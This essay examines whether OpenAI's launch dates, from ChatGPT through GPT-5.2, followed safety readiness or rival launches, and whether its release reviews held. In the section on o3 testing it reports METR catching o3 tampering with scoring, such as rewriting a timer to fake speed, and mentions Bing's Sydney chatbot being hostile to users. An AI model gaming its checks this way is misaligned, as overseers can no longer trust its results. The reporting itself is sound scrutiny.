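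Brockman gave Stratechery a different reason. He thought of GPT-4 as the launch that mattered, and of ChatGPT as a way to get the systems for serving a language model working under real conditions before March. He summed up his thinking as "We just need to get the infrastructure out first." On this account, OpenAI released ChatGPT to prepare for a later product, rather than for safety or in response to a rival. Brockman was speaking almost four years later, and he has a financial interest in how the story is told. He disclosed a stake in OpenAI worth $30 billion at a trial in May 2026, according to Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*.

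His remarks from 2023 are messier. Citing an interview he gave to Fortune, Tech Newsday's *OpenAI execs shocked by ChatGPT’s popularity* reported that releasing the chatbot was a last-ditch effort. Test users hadn't known what to ask it, and an attempt to build expert chatbots for particular fields had failed. Business Insider summarized a similar story from Forbes, in which OpenAI had set the chatbot aside around the time the image generator Stable Diffusion was becoming popular, and was working on alternatives. It revived the project in November.

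That reversal is the most useful fact about the launch date. OpenAI could have learned as much from users in September as in November, yet in the fall it was shelving the chatbot. The official reason, learning from users, can therefore explain why OpenAI was willing to launch but not why it changed its mind.

| Reason | Where it comes from | Why a chatbot before GPT-4? | Why November? |
|---|---|---|---|
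| Feedback from users | OpenAI, at launch | The lessons could go into GPT-4 | Doesn't explain it |
| Testing the infrastructure | Brockman, 2026 | A rehearsal for the bigger launch | Partly, since GPT-4 was only months away |
| Specialist chatbots had failed | Brockman, 2023 | The general chatbot was what was left | Explains it |
| Getting out before a rival | Inferred from the circumstances | GPT-4 wasn't ready | Explains it, if leaders expected a rival soon |

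The circumstances fit the last row. Two months earlier, Altman had emailed the board about releasing an open model before Stability could, so he was capable of timing a release against a competitor. Anthropic, a rival lab founded by former OpenAI employees in 2021, had also already built a chatbot, Claude, and was holding it back. If OpenAI's leaders knew or suspected this, they had a reason to hurry that was unrelated to learning from users. This evidence is circumstantial, but so is the case against it, because the failure of the specialist chatbots and worry about a rival could easily both have pushed OpenAI to release quickly.

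### A success that nobody planned

The best argument against a commercial plot is that OpenAI expected little from ChatGPT. "None of us were that enamored by it," Brockman told Forbes in 2023. He later told Stratechery that the company had about 200 testers for the chatbot and had to pay them to use it. He attributed the low expectations to GPT-4, because once staff had used the new model, they saw mostly flaws in the old one.

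Employees ran a betting pool on how many people would try ChatGPT in its first week, according to a passage from The Atlantic that Willison (2023) quoted. The highest guess was 100,000, but ChatGPT reached a million users within five days. OpenAI hadn't prepared for that much demand. Brockman recalled every system breaking and said the login page became one of the main bottlenecks.

If OpenAI had planned ChatGPT as a business triumph, it would have made sure that customers could log in. This rules out the simplest version of the commercial reading, in which OpenAI expected large profits and presented the launch as research. OpenAI may still have feared that a rival would release first. A company trying to beat a rival only has to release something sooner, and it may be willing to release something it thinks is mediocre. Low expectations even make a hurried launch more likely, because a company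 that expects few users sees little to lose by skipping preparation.

OpenAI probably released ChatGPT for a mix of reasons. Its belief in learning from users made a quick release of an older model seem harmless, even useful. The choice of month most likely came down to something more immediate, whether a stalled project, the coming launch of GPT-4 or a competitor.

The surprise is also a problem for the theory behind iterative deployment. Technically, ChatGPT was about as small a step as OpenAI could have taken. Developers could already use GPT-3.5 through the API, and OpenAI had added training for conversation and a simple page to type into. If small steps in capability had small effects, few people should have noticed the launch. A supporter of iterative deployment can reply that the surprise shows why deployment is necessary, since no amount of laboratory testing would have predicted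 it. I think both the objection and the reply are right. OpenAI learned something from the launch that it couldn't have learned otherwise, but everyone else found out at the same time and had no time to adapt.

### What the directors heard

OpenAI's nonprofit board, which was supposed to put the mission ahead of investors' interests, didn't know that ChatGPT was coming. Helen Toner, a former director, first made this public in May 2024, saying "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter" (Fortune, 2024). She repeated the claim under oath in a video deposition played in May 2026 at the trial in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The Daily Journal reported that she also said she "was used to" the board not being informed about things. According to Slashdot's summary of the testimony, she first heard of the release when an employee asked another director whether the board knew about it. This differs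 slightly from her 2024 account, but in both accounts the news didn't come from management.

Shivon Zilis, a second former director, backed Toner up, testifying that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026). Neither witness is neutral. Toner voted to fire Altman in 2023 and lost her own seat when he returned. Zilis works for Neuralink, a company owned by Musk, who brought the lawsuit, and is the mother of four of his children. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Altman rejected testimony portraying him as dishonest, but it doesn't report him addressing the ChatGPT launch.

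The executives may have had an innocent reason for not calling a board meeting: they saw ChatGPT as a new interface for a model that was already on sale. Defenders of Altman made roughly this argument in 2024, noting that GPT-3.5 was already available. Marcus replied in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection* that the earlier version was a tool for programmers, whereas ChatGPT was a consumer product that imitated a person, and that the board should have known it was being developed.

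The innocent explanation fits what OpenAI expected at the time, so the silence is poor evidence that anyone was hiding a commercial plan. It is stronger evidence of weak oversight. Tasha McCauley, another former director, testified that the nonprofit structure was meant to resist pressure from investors but needed the company's leaders to keep the board informed, the Piedmont Exedra reported. If executives tell the board only about launches they expect to be important, the board won't hear about the ones they underestimate, and this forecast was wrong by a factor of ten. Safety employees who didn't know about the launch couldn't object to it either.

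### The forecasters' advice

By early 2023 OpenAI had a hit product and a much better model waiting behind it. It also had some unwelcome advice.

In the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI discussed "acceleration risk", the danger that a release would set off a race in which developers lower their safety standards and build powerful AI sooner. It gave this risk as one of its reasons for spending six months on safety work. It also recruited forecasters, chosen for their track records in prediction contests, and asked them how changes to the timing, publicity and sale of GPT-4 would affect signs of acceleration. They predicted that several changes would reduce acceleration, including waiting a further six months and publicizing GPT-4 more quietly than GPT-3.

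OpenAI released GPT-4 in March. It didn't say in the system card why it hadn't waited longer or when the forecasters had given their answers. If they answered in March, OpenAI turned down their main suggestion outright. If they answered in the fall, "a further six months" may have counted from an earlier planned release date, and some of the delay that followed could have been a response to their advice.

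OpenAI partly addressed the question of publicity. It wrote that recent launches had shown the limits of a quiet approach, especially when a release makes new abilities easy to use. It didn't name ChatGPT, but ChatGPT had launched very quietly and still caused a sensation. OpenAI didn't keep GPT-4 quiet, however. It worked with launch partners and used the first paragraph of its technical report to advertise a score in the top 10% on a simulated bar exam.

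The forecasts weren't binding, and OpenAI could have had decent reasons to go ahead. The forecasters had predicted only that a delay would reduce racing, and a company could agree and still think the benefit too small. OpenAI called the forecasting method experimental. After ChatGPT, it could also have argued that the race had already started. Its theory of iterative deployment also implies that waiting longer has a downside for safety.

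A company interested only in revenue would have had little reason to commission these forecasts, let alone publish the embarrassing part, which is evidence of OpenAI's sincerity. But the advice concerned the danger that OpenAI's charter had warned about, and following it would have meant giving up half a year of sales when demand was highest. OpenAI accepted the first six months of delay, much of which it spent improving the product, but not another six, which would mainly have benefited everyone else. It was clearly thinking about competition, since it cited "the competitive landscape", along with safety, as a reason for not publishing the model's size or how it had trained it.

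### *Decoding Intentions*

Toner had criticized the ChatGPT launch in print before she said anything about the board. In October 2023, while she was still a director of OpenAI, she and her co-authors published a CSET paper on costly signals, *Decoding Intentions*. They wrote it mainly to help policymakers work out what companies and governments intend, and one of its three case studies covers the release of language models.

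*Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 paper co-written by Helen Toner, then an OpenAI board member, credited OpenAI for the GPT-4 system card, which researchers had received well. But it argued that the card had done little to convince a wider audience that the company cared about safety, because the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. The paper contrasted this with Anthropic, which had held Claude back until another company released something similar. It said this showed Anthropic's willingness to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting that the release of ChatGPT appeared to spur", a passage quoted in The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*. It classed Anthropic's restraint as a continuing cost, one of its four kinds of costly signal.

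Toner and her co-authors wrote that OpenAI had intended ChatGPT to be fairly inconspicuous, and they criticized the launch for its effects. The Decoder overstated this criticism when it described the paper as accusing OpenAI of deliberately fueling the hype about AI.

According to Futurism, Altman reprimanded Toner in an email that The New York Times saw, telling her that the paper put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company over a data breach. The Decoder, citing The New Yorker, reported that he then tried to get her off the board, and that other directors concluded he had misrepresented their views to one another while doing so. Altman reportedly admitted to being "ham-fisted" but denied being manipulative.

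A chief executive has some reason to be annoyed when a director publicly praises a competitor during a federal investigation. But his reported objection was that the paper might harm OpenAI, which doesn't settle whether the comparison was fair.

The comparison with Anthropic was fair about ChatGPT. Anthropic had a chatbot and gave up the chance to release first, which a company concerned only with growth would have been unlikely to do. OpenAI took that chance, even if it didn't realize how much it was worth. The comparison is less fair to OpenAI as a whole. When OpenAI released ChatGPT, it was also holding back a more capable model, GPT-4. It held GPT-4 back for another three and a half months, while millions of people were showing how much they wanted a better chatbot.

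## Did later launch dates follow safety readiness or rivals' launches?

After GPT-4, OpenAI launched models increasingly often while the market grew more crowded. The table lists three of those launches, and one public promise to launch sooner, alongside what competitors were doing at the time.

| Date | What OpenAI did | Nearest rival event | OpenAI's reason for the timing | State of the safety work |
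|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 13, 2024 | Launched GPT-4o | Google's developer conference, May 14 | None in its reply to the Washington Post, which defended the testing | Tests for catastrophic risk finished in one week; system card published August 8 |
| January 27, 2025 | Altman promised to bring releases forward | Success of DeepSeek's R1 model that month | It was "invigorating" to have a new competitor | Unknown, because Altman didn't say which releases |
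| April 16, 2025 | Launched o3 and o4-mini | No single event; insiders cited pressure from Meta, Google and xAI | Advances in reasoning let it improve models more often | Internal review finished; some outside testers reportedly had only days |
| December 11, 2025 | Launched GPT-5.2 | Google's Gemini 3 Pro, in November | The model had been "in the works" for months | OpenAI said it had followed its safety protocols |

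An OpenAI launch may fall close to a rival's by coincidence, and this becomes more likely as the number of rivals grows. If competitors held 24 notable launches or events a year at random times (an invented number), there would be about a 75% chance that at least one fell in the three weeks before any given OpenAI launch. The release of GPT-5.2 about three weeks after Gemini 3 Pro is therefore weak evidence on its own that OpenAI was responding to a rival. But a launch would have only about a 9% chance of falling exactly one working day before a rival's event, as GPT-4o's did, so that date is much harder to attribute to coincidence.

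If a company chooses a launch date to beat a rival, that shows only that competition affected the date. A company could finish its safety work in March, hold the model back for marketing reasons, and launch in May to upstage Google. To show that competition made the launch less safe, a critic needs evidence that the safety work was unfinished or that the company ignored its findings.

### GPT-4o and the week of testing

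GPT-4o, a model that handles text, images and audio, was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, the rules for rating dangerous capabilities that it first published in 2023. In a July 2024 article reprinted by the Sun Journal, The Washington Post cited three people familiar with the matter who said some members of the safety team had felt pressured to rush the tests to meet a May launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. "We basically failed at the process," one of them said. The testers completed the work in a single week, although employees complained, and OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before testing began.

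OpenAI disputed the conclusion more than the facts. Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A representative of the preparedness team, which evaluates catastrophic risks, confirmed that the tests took one week and said this was enough time. He also called the timing "squeezed" and said the team was rethinking its whole approach.

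The team had prepared for the short testing period. In April, the representative agreed on a fallback plan with OpenAI's leaders, including Mira Murati, then its chief technology officer. If the tests found anything alarming, the company would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team spent the last few weeks rehearsing, and booked human evaluators in several cities so they could start as soon as the model arrived. This cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The team also warned the Safety Advisory Group, the internal advisers who review the results and recommend changes, that it would have little time to analyze them.

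Under the fallback plan, a bad test result would have changed which model OpenAI launched, but not when. The plan is to OpenAI's credit, because the company had arranged in advance not to ship a version that failed. It also makes the party look less damning, since OpenAI would have had something to launch either way. But the fixed timing counts against the view that iterative deployment was a sincere safety strategy, because OpenAI's leaders had set the date and the safety team had to work out how much testing it could fit in before then.

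Nobody the Post quoted said that OpenAI had ignored a danger found in the tests. The process dismayed many employees even though they expected the model to pass. A week may be long enough to run planned tests, but it leaves little time to investigate a strange result, and the advisers had to judge the scores in a hurry. The best evidence that the week was too short comes from OpenAI itself. The representative recalled that the team's conclusion afterward was "Let's not do it again," and Held said the company would allow more time in future.

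According to Held, OpenAI initially held back some of GPT-4o's multimedia features to continue safety work on them. So the company was willing to delay parts of the product, as long as it had something to show on May 13. It didn't publish the *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) and the model's risk ratings until 87 days after the launch.

### Did Altman move the date to beat Google?

The Post reported that OpenAI's leaders set the date, but not why they chose it. The claim that they were trying to beat Google comes from a lawsuit, Raine v. OpenAI. Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company and Altman in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide following months of conversations with ChatGPT. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported their allegation that Altman had moved up the deadline to compete with Google, and that this "made proper safety testing impossible".

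The *First Amended Complaint*, a later version by the family's lawyers at Edelson PC, is more specific. It alleges that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later in 2024, but that Altman moved the launch up to May 13 after learning Google would unveil a new Gemini model on May 14. It also alleges that Altman personally overruled safety staff who asked for more time to look for ways people could misuse the model.

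The evidence for these allegations varies. The complaint cites news reports for the single week of testing, which OpenAI has confirmed. It gives no source for the original launch date, for what Altman knew about Google's plans, or for the claim that he overruled anyone. It also says that OpenAI compressed "months" of planned testing into that week, but the Post didn't say how long the tests should have taken. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, told Time that OpenAI tested for a week instead of months because "they wanted to beat Google Gemini". He may have learned this from documents or witnesses, but he is also paid to argue the family's case.

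Other plaintiffs have since made the same claim. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), for instance, alleges that Altman overruled the safety team, and cites an employee's 2024 remark to the Post about the party. This repetition doesn't make the claim more likely to be true, because the complaints all rely on the same few sources.

The courts are a long way from deciding whether the allegation is true. In January 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered that the Raine case and 12 others proceed together (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). By July there were about two dozen such cases, and plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). In August the judge was still approving the lawyers who would lead the plaintiffs'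 side (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). If the cases get far enough that OpenAI has to hand over internal emails, those could show when it first planned to launch GPT-4o, and whether and why it changed the date.

Even if the allegation is true, it wouldn't show that the rush caused the harm the Raines are suing over. The rushed tests in the Post's account were for catastrophes, which OpenAI defined as events that kill or severely harm many people or do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They weren't designed to assess how a chatbot responds to a distressed teenager over several months.

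The complaint has better evidence about a different set of tests. Its inference that OpenAI originally tested GPT-4o with single questions, recording one answer to each, is based on the system card for GPT-5, which was released in August 2025. GPT-4o had a perfect score on those tests for handling requests for self-harm instructions, but its score fell to 73.5% when OpenAI later tested it with conversations of several turns. A month of single questions would have missed this problem just as a week did, so the flaw was in the design of the test. More time might have helped someone notice the flaw, but there is no way to know.

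OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it had "learned over time" that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Iterative deployment is supposed to provide this kind of lesson, but a tester could also have learned it before launch by having long conversations with the model.

### Altman's answer to DeepSeek

In January 2025, DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, alarmed American competitors with R1, a model that performed very well for its price. Late on January 27, Altman replied in a post that The Hill quoted. He called R1 impressive, promised that OpenAI would deliver much better models, and said it was "legit invigorating to have a new competitor!" He then added, "we will pull up some releases."

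OpenAI's chief executive said publicly that the company would "pull up" releases, meaning bring them forward, because of a rival's success. He didn't mention safety or anything OpenAI hoped to learn from users. His statement is on the record, unlike the claims about GPT-4o, which rely on anonymous sources or a lawsuit.

The post is weaker evidence of what OpenAI then did. Altman didn't name the releases or say how far he would move them. BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype* guessed that he meant o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI had already unveiled. o3 came out 11 weeks later, but we can't tell whether that was early without knowing the original date. Altman may also have only been reassuring customers and investors, which he could do without moving any release.

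If Altman did what he promised, OpenAI may have cut safety work short, or finished it sooner by assigning more people and computers to it. Or the models may already have been ready, which would mean that something other than safety had set their original dates. Only cutting safety work short would have made the releases less safe, but none of these explanations fits the idea that OpenAI launches a model when it is ready and for no other reason.

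### Testers with days instead of months

On April 11, 2025, five days before OpenAI launched o3 and the smaller o4-mini, the Financial Times reported that the company had cut safety testing from months to days (Semafor, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, 2025). According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, the newspaper compared six months of testing for GPT-4 with days for o3. People involved said the tests had become less thorough and lacked resources. Sources told the newspaper that OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI.

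The comparison with GPT-4 exaggerates the change, because OpenAI spent much of those six months retraining GPT-4, not testing it. At least one tester also had more than a few days with o3. OpenAI (2025) wrote in the models' system card that METR, a nonprofit that assesses whether advanced AI could cause catastrophes, had worked on o3 and o4-mini over 15 days.

METR described its evaluation as done "in a relatively short time" and with only simple software for letting the model act on its own, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. It expected that more effort would have brought out stronger performance. According to a correction in All Global News' *OpenAI Partner Limited Testing Time for O3 AI Model*, METR didn't mean that it had less time than for o1, an earlier model, so its remark isn't evidence that OpenAI was giving it less and less time.

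In those 15 days, METR did catch o3 cheating in about 1% of its attempts at tasks. On one task, making a program run faster, o3 tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs, for instance by rewriting the timer so that the program seemed almost instantaneous. OpenAI published this in the system card. METR didn't think its results showed that o3 posed a significant catastrophic risk, so it would be unfair to accuse OpenAI of launching over METR's objection. But METR warned that tests of a finished model can offer only limited assurance, however long they take.

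The Financial Times report also covered OpenAI's commitment to train special versions of its models for dangerous uses, such as work on biological weapons, to find out how much a determined person could get out of them. According to The Decoder's summary, OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. The safety report for o3-mini, a smaller model from earlier in 2025, included such a result for GPT-4o but not for any newer model. OpenAI replied that no agreed standard requires such training, and that it follows best practice and documents what it does. This complaint is more serious than the one about shorter testing times, because a company can run a test faster without losing much but learns nothing from a test it doesn't run.

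### The "code red" of December 2025

In late 2022, Google declared a "code red" because it feared that ChatGPT could threaten its search business. Three years later, Altman declared a code red at OpenAI because of competition from Google. Goldman (2025) reported that his memo to staff followed the release of Gemini 3 and came while Anthropic and Meta were also competing hard.

In his memo, Altman postponed several projects to put more staff and computing power into ChatGPT. OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 ten days later, on December 11. TechRadar's *OpenAI races Gemini 3 to the top with GPT‑5.2 drop this week* had reported that OpenAI first planned the launch for later in the month and brought it forward in direct response to Gemini 3. Some employees apparently wanted to postpone the launch, according to IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman's OpenAI Rushes GPT-5.2 to Market After 'Code Red'*.

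OpenAI denied rushing GPT-5.2. Fidji Simo, who ran its applications business, told reporters that the code red "helps with the release of this model" but wasn't the reason it was coming out that week. Kahn (2025) noted in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* that some business customers had been testing the model for several weeks, which would mean a version existed before the memo. According to VentureBeat, Max Schwarzer, who led the team that refines models after their main training, told reporters that OpenAI had been planning the release for a very long time.

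Most of this is compatible with TechRadar's account, because a company can work on a model for many months and then move the launch by two weeks. The only direct conflict is over why OpenAI picked that week. Simo spoke on the record, while TechRadar relied on unnamed sources, but she had good reason not to sound panicked. The customers' early access confirms that OpenAI took more than ten days to build the model, which was never seriously disputed. It is weak evidence about safety, because those customers were testing how well the model did their work.

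Even if Google did determine the week GPT-5.2 launched, there is little evidence that safety suffered. The employees who wanted a delay reportedly wanted it to improve the model. Simo said that OpenAI releases models only when it is confident that "the safety protocols have been followed", and that GPT-5.2 did better than earlier models on self-harm and emotional reliance. Her statement isn't proof, but no contrary account has emerged from inside the company, as one did after GPT-4o.

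On the same day, OpenAI postponed ChatGPT's "adult mode", which it had promised for December, to the first quarter of 2026. Simo said the company was still working on how to identify teenagers without mistaking adults for them, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025). The date slipped because a safeguard wasn't ready, as we would expect if iterative deployment was a sincere safety strategy. This is modest evidence, since the code red had also taken resources away from side projects, and a feature that exposed children to sexual content would have been a commercial disaster. The delays of 2026, when OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), involved more valuable products.

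### Can a shorter test be good enough?

OpenAI and its defenders have three replies to the charge that it tests too quickly, and the evidence for them is uneven.

Computers now do much of OpenAI's safety testing. The company said in April 2025 that it had built a growing set of automated tests to keep up with more frequent releases, and that experts still investigated some questions in depth. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, told the Financial Times that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The system card for o3 supports the claim about automation, since a program graded the model's answers in the tests for forbidden content. But the card gives no total for those answers, and one category had only 30 prompts, so it doesn't show how much time this saved. More importantly, such tests find only the failures that somebody has thought to test for.

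In every category of OpenAI's standard test, o3 avoided forbidden content at least 98% of the time. A test that nearly every model passes is of little use for judging the next one, so OpenAI had written a harder set, on which o3 scored 92%. The same limit applies to GPT-4o's perfect score on single questions about self-harm. Automation saves time on known problems, but the argument for iterative deployment depends on problems that nobody foresaw.

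Another reply is that testers can start before a model is finished, using intermediate versions, called checkpoints, that developers save during training. OpenAI tested checkpoints of o3, and its fallback plan for GPT-4o depended on a version the team had already tested. A former technical employee told the Financial Times that relying on checkpoints was bad practice because the company may release something different from what it tested. OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models.

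That may be true of o3, but it wasn't true of GPT-4, whose outside testers never had the more capable version that the public got. For o3, OpenAI wrote that outside assessors received both early checkpoints and final launch candidates, but also that METR evaluated earlier checkpoints. OpenAI's practice was better for GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from June 2026. METR had access to the final checkpoint, a version without the usual safeguards, and the model's raw reasoning, though it still needed OpenAI's approval for what it published (METR, 2026).

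One could still reply that a small step needs less testing than a big one. This follows from the continuity premise, and OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it could sometimes improve models "without major new training runs". If a new model differs from the last in only a few respects, it makes sense to concentrate testing on those.

The launches in the table don't fit this reply well. METR found that o3 was better at working on its own than any other public model, and better than earlier trends had predicted. On OpenAI's test of professional tasks, GPT-5.2 matched or beat human experts 70.9% of the time, compared with 38.8% for GPT-5 four months earlier. An OpenAI research executive also told reporters that the company had improved the model's initial training. GPT-5.2 looks like a small step when compared with GPT-5.1, which was less than a month old and scored almost 5 percentage points lower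 on a test of software development. But a lab that tests each small step lightly because it resembles the last may never test the large change that those steps can add up to within a few months.

### Why launch on a rival's date?

Iterative deployment favors launching often. At a TED conference in April 2025, in remarks that the Raine complaint quotes, Altman said that OpenAI learns to build safe systems by deploying them and "getting feedback while the stakes are relatively low". That is a reason to launch GPT-4o at some point, but not to prefer May 13 to May 20, because users would have provided the same feedback a week later. The aim of giving society time to adapt favors the later date, if anything, since two big announcements in two days leave people with more to absorb at once.

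A rival's launch can affect safety because withholding a dangerous capability protects people less once they can get it elsewhere. When OpenAI announced the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the day before it released o3, it said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, and would disclose the adjustment publicly. This policy could justify relaxing a safeguard after a competitor has released something dangerous, but not hurrying to launch the day before Google's conference, when Google hadn't released anything yet.

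## Did OpenAI's own release checks hold when they were inconvenient?

A rival can influence a launch date without making the launch dangerous, as long as someone inside the company can stop it. This matters more under iterative deployment than under a policy of waiting, because uncertainty about a model becomes a reason to release it. Before the release, someone has to judge whether what the company expects to learn from users justifies the risk to them.

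### The Deployment Safety Board

The Deployment Safety Board (DSB), which OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft, was responsible for release checks on OpenAI's most capable models. Microsoft (2023) described the board in a document for the British government. AGORA's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)* (2023), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, dates that document to October 26, 2023.

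OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on capability thresholds, and the board had to review any model that reached one before it was first released or used in a product. Teams documented in detail how they had searched for, measured and dealt with the model's risks, and the review included finding out what the model could do. Microsoft then reviewed the finished product, where it could add more safeguards and measure their effect.

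The companies set up this process in 2021, well before any law required it, and Microsoft said they had used it on several models, including GPT-4. This slightly supports the view that iterative deployment was a sincere safety strategy. But a review board is easy to set up and becomes inconvenient only when it holds back a release. In its description of the DSB, Microsoft did not mention any launch the board had delayed.

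Most of what outsiders know about how the board fared comes from former OpenAI staff and directors, several of whom testified in Musk v. Altman. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued the company in 2024, alleging that it had abandoned its charitable purpose, and the case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026.

News reports of the trial sometimes confuse two incidents. For example, Business Insider's *Sam Altman had a bad day in court* reports a witness saying that Altman gave a false reason for not reviewing GPT-4 Turbo, an updated GPT-4, "before its launch in India". The launch in India was Microsoft's test of an earlier version of GPT-4. The false reason concerned GPT-4 Turbo and was unrelated to India.

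### Microsoft's test in India

Microsoft gave some users in India access to a version of GPT-4 through Bing, apparently before the Bing chatbot's public launch in February 2023. It did so without clearance from the DSB and against OpenAI's advice, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing*, which summarized reporting by The New Yorker. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesperson, told The New York Times that the tests hadn't involved GPT-4, but the company later confirmed that they had. In a February 2023 statement quoted in Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot Sydney*, Microsoft had said only that it began testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models".

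If this account is right, OpenAI gave good advice and its partner ignored it, so the incident is poor evidence that OpenAI put money before safety. It is better evidence that a joint board like the DSB can't stop a launch if either company can go ahead without the board's approval.

OpenAI handled the aftermath less well. Tasha McCauley, then a director, heard about the test informally after a board meeting at which Altman hadn't mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, said the incident was "kind of completely ignored". Confronting Microsoft would have been awkward because it was OpenAI's main investor and put in another $10 billion in 2023, but nobody has produced evidence that this is why OpenAI didn't pursue the matter.

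The test probably put few people in danger. It started with a small group of users, as eight OpenAI employees had recommended in March 2022, although they also wanted the company to analyze the risks first. The precedent is more worrying. Members of the public were apparently using a version of GPT-4 while OpenAI was still holding it back. A partner that skips the review of a fairly harmless model, and suffers no known consequence, has little reason to wait for the review of a dangerous one.

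Microsoft's trials in India also produced a warning that the company didn't act on in time. In February 2023 the new Bing chatbot became notorious for hostile and disturbing conversations, including one in which it told a New York Times columnist that its real name was Sydney. *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023) reported that Sydney had been rattling users months earlier. It isn't clear whether those users were talking to GPT-4 or an older model. Either way, a small group of users had found the fault in trials, and Microsoft went ahead with the wider launch with the fault still there. By October 2023, Microsoft was limiting the number of exchanges in a Bing session to keep long conversations from drifting.

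### The exemption for GPT-4 Turbo

Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer until 2024, testified about the other incident in a recorded deposition played in court on May 6, 2026. According to *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026), she said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model didn't need to go through the DSB. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman was telling the truth, she answered, "No."

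Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, who joined OpenAI as general counsel and is now chief strategy officer. She testified that the two men had told her different things, so she had the board review the model anyway. Slashdot's summary, *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court*, says McCauley testified about the same claim and identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo.

According to Murati, the DSB did review the model. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked an expert witness, Columbia law professor David Schizer, to assume instead that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer replied that a board couldn't accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, Piedmont Exedra reported. His opinion depends on those assumptions, and Murati's testimony contradicts the first.

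Her "no" doesn't establish whether Altman lied or was mistaken, because she could compare what the two men told her but couldn't know what either had been thinking. An honest misunderstanding is at least possible. The DSB reviewed only models that reached certain thresholds, and somebody had to decide whether an update to a model it had already seen needed review. If Kwon gave a qualified answer to that question, Altman may have missed the qualification.

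Whichever it was, the check held because Murati made a second call. If she had taken her chief executive's word for it, the model would apparently have skipped the review. OpenAI narrowly passes the constraint test here, and the credit belongs more to Murati than to the procedure.

In a third, similar episode in late 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that a safety panel had approved the features of a forthcoming model, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the paperwork and found that "the most controversial features had not, in fact" been approved. This account comes from posts by the journalist Ronan Farrow, so it is less direct than Murati's sworn statement. Toner could check the claim because Altman had raised the subject, but she and the other directors had no chance to ask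 about ChatGPT, which management launched without telling them.

| Incident | What happened | Did the review take place? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in India | Microsoft tested the model through Bing, reportedly against OpenAI's advice | Not before the test | Press reports, in Madhyamam's summary; Microsoft confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 |
| Features of a forthcoming model, late 2022 | Altman allegedly told directors that a safety panel had approved them | Not for the most controversial features, when Toner checked | Farrow's posts, in IBTimes UK's summary |
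| GPT-4 Turbo | Altman told Murati that the lawyers had exempted it | Yes, because Murati insisted | Murati's sworn testimony |

### Who called the witnesses?

Murati, Toner, McCauley and former safety employee Rosie Campbell testified in a week when Musk's side was presenting its case. Musk owns xAI, which competes with OpenAI, and OpenAI argued that he had sued to damage a competitor. Some of the witnesses also had their own interests. Murati now runs a rival AI company, and Toner and McCauley had voted to fire Altman and left the board after he returned. Schizer was charging Musk's lawyers $1,500 an hour.

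This doesn't make the testimony false, but it affects how much we should infer from it. Suppose a careful company has a 95% chance of following its review rules on each of 20 releases (both numbers are invented). The chance that it breaks the rules at least once is 64%, so an opposing lawyer with access to its records would usually find something embarrassing. The chance of two or more lapses is about 26%, and of three or more about 8%. A single incident would therefore be weak evidence about OpenAI. The two occasions on which Altman reportedly gave colleagues a wrong account of a safety approval are harder to explain as bad luck, especially since they came within about a year of each other. The India test is weaker evidence about OpenAI because Microsoft carried it out.

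Campbell is one of the more credible witnesses because her testimony didn't fully support Musk's case. She worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, most recently on its AGI Readiness team, which studied how to prepare for very advanced AI. She testified that the company became more focused on products during those years and got rid of both its long-term safety teams, and that about half of her own team left instead of taking other jobs there. In her view, OpenAI would struggle to achieve its mission without long-term safety work.

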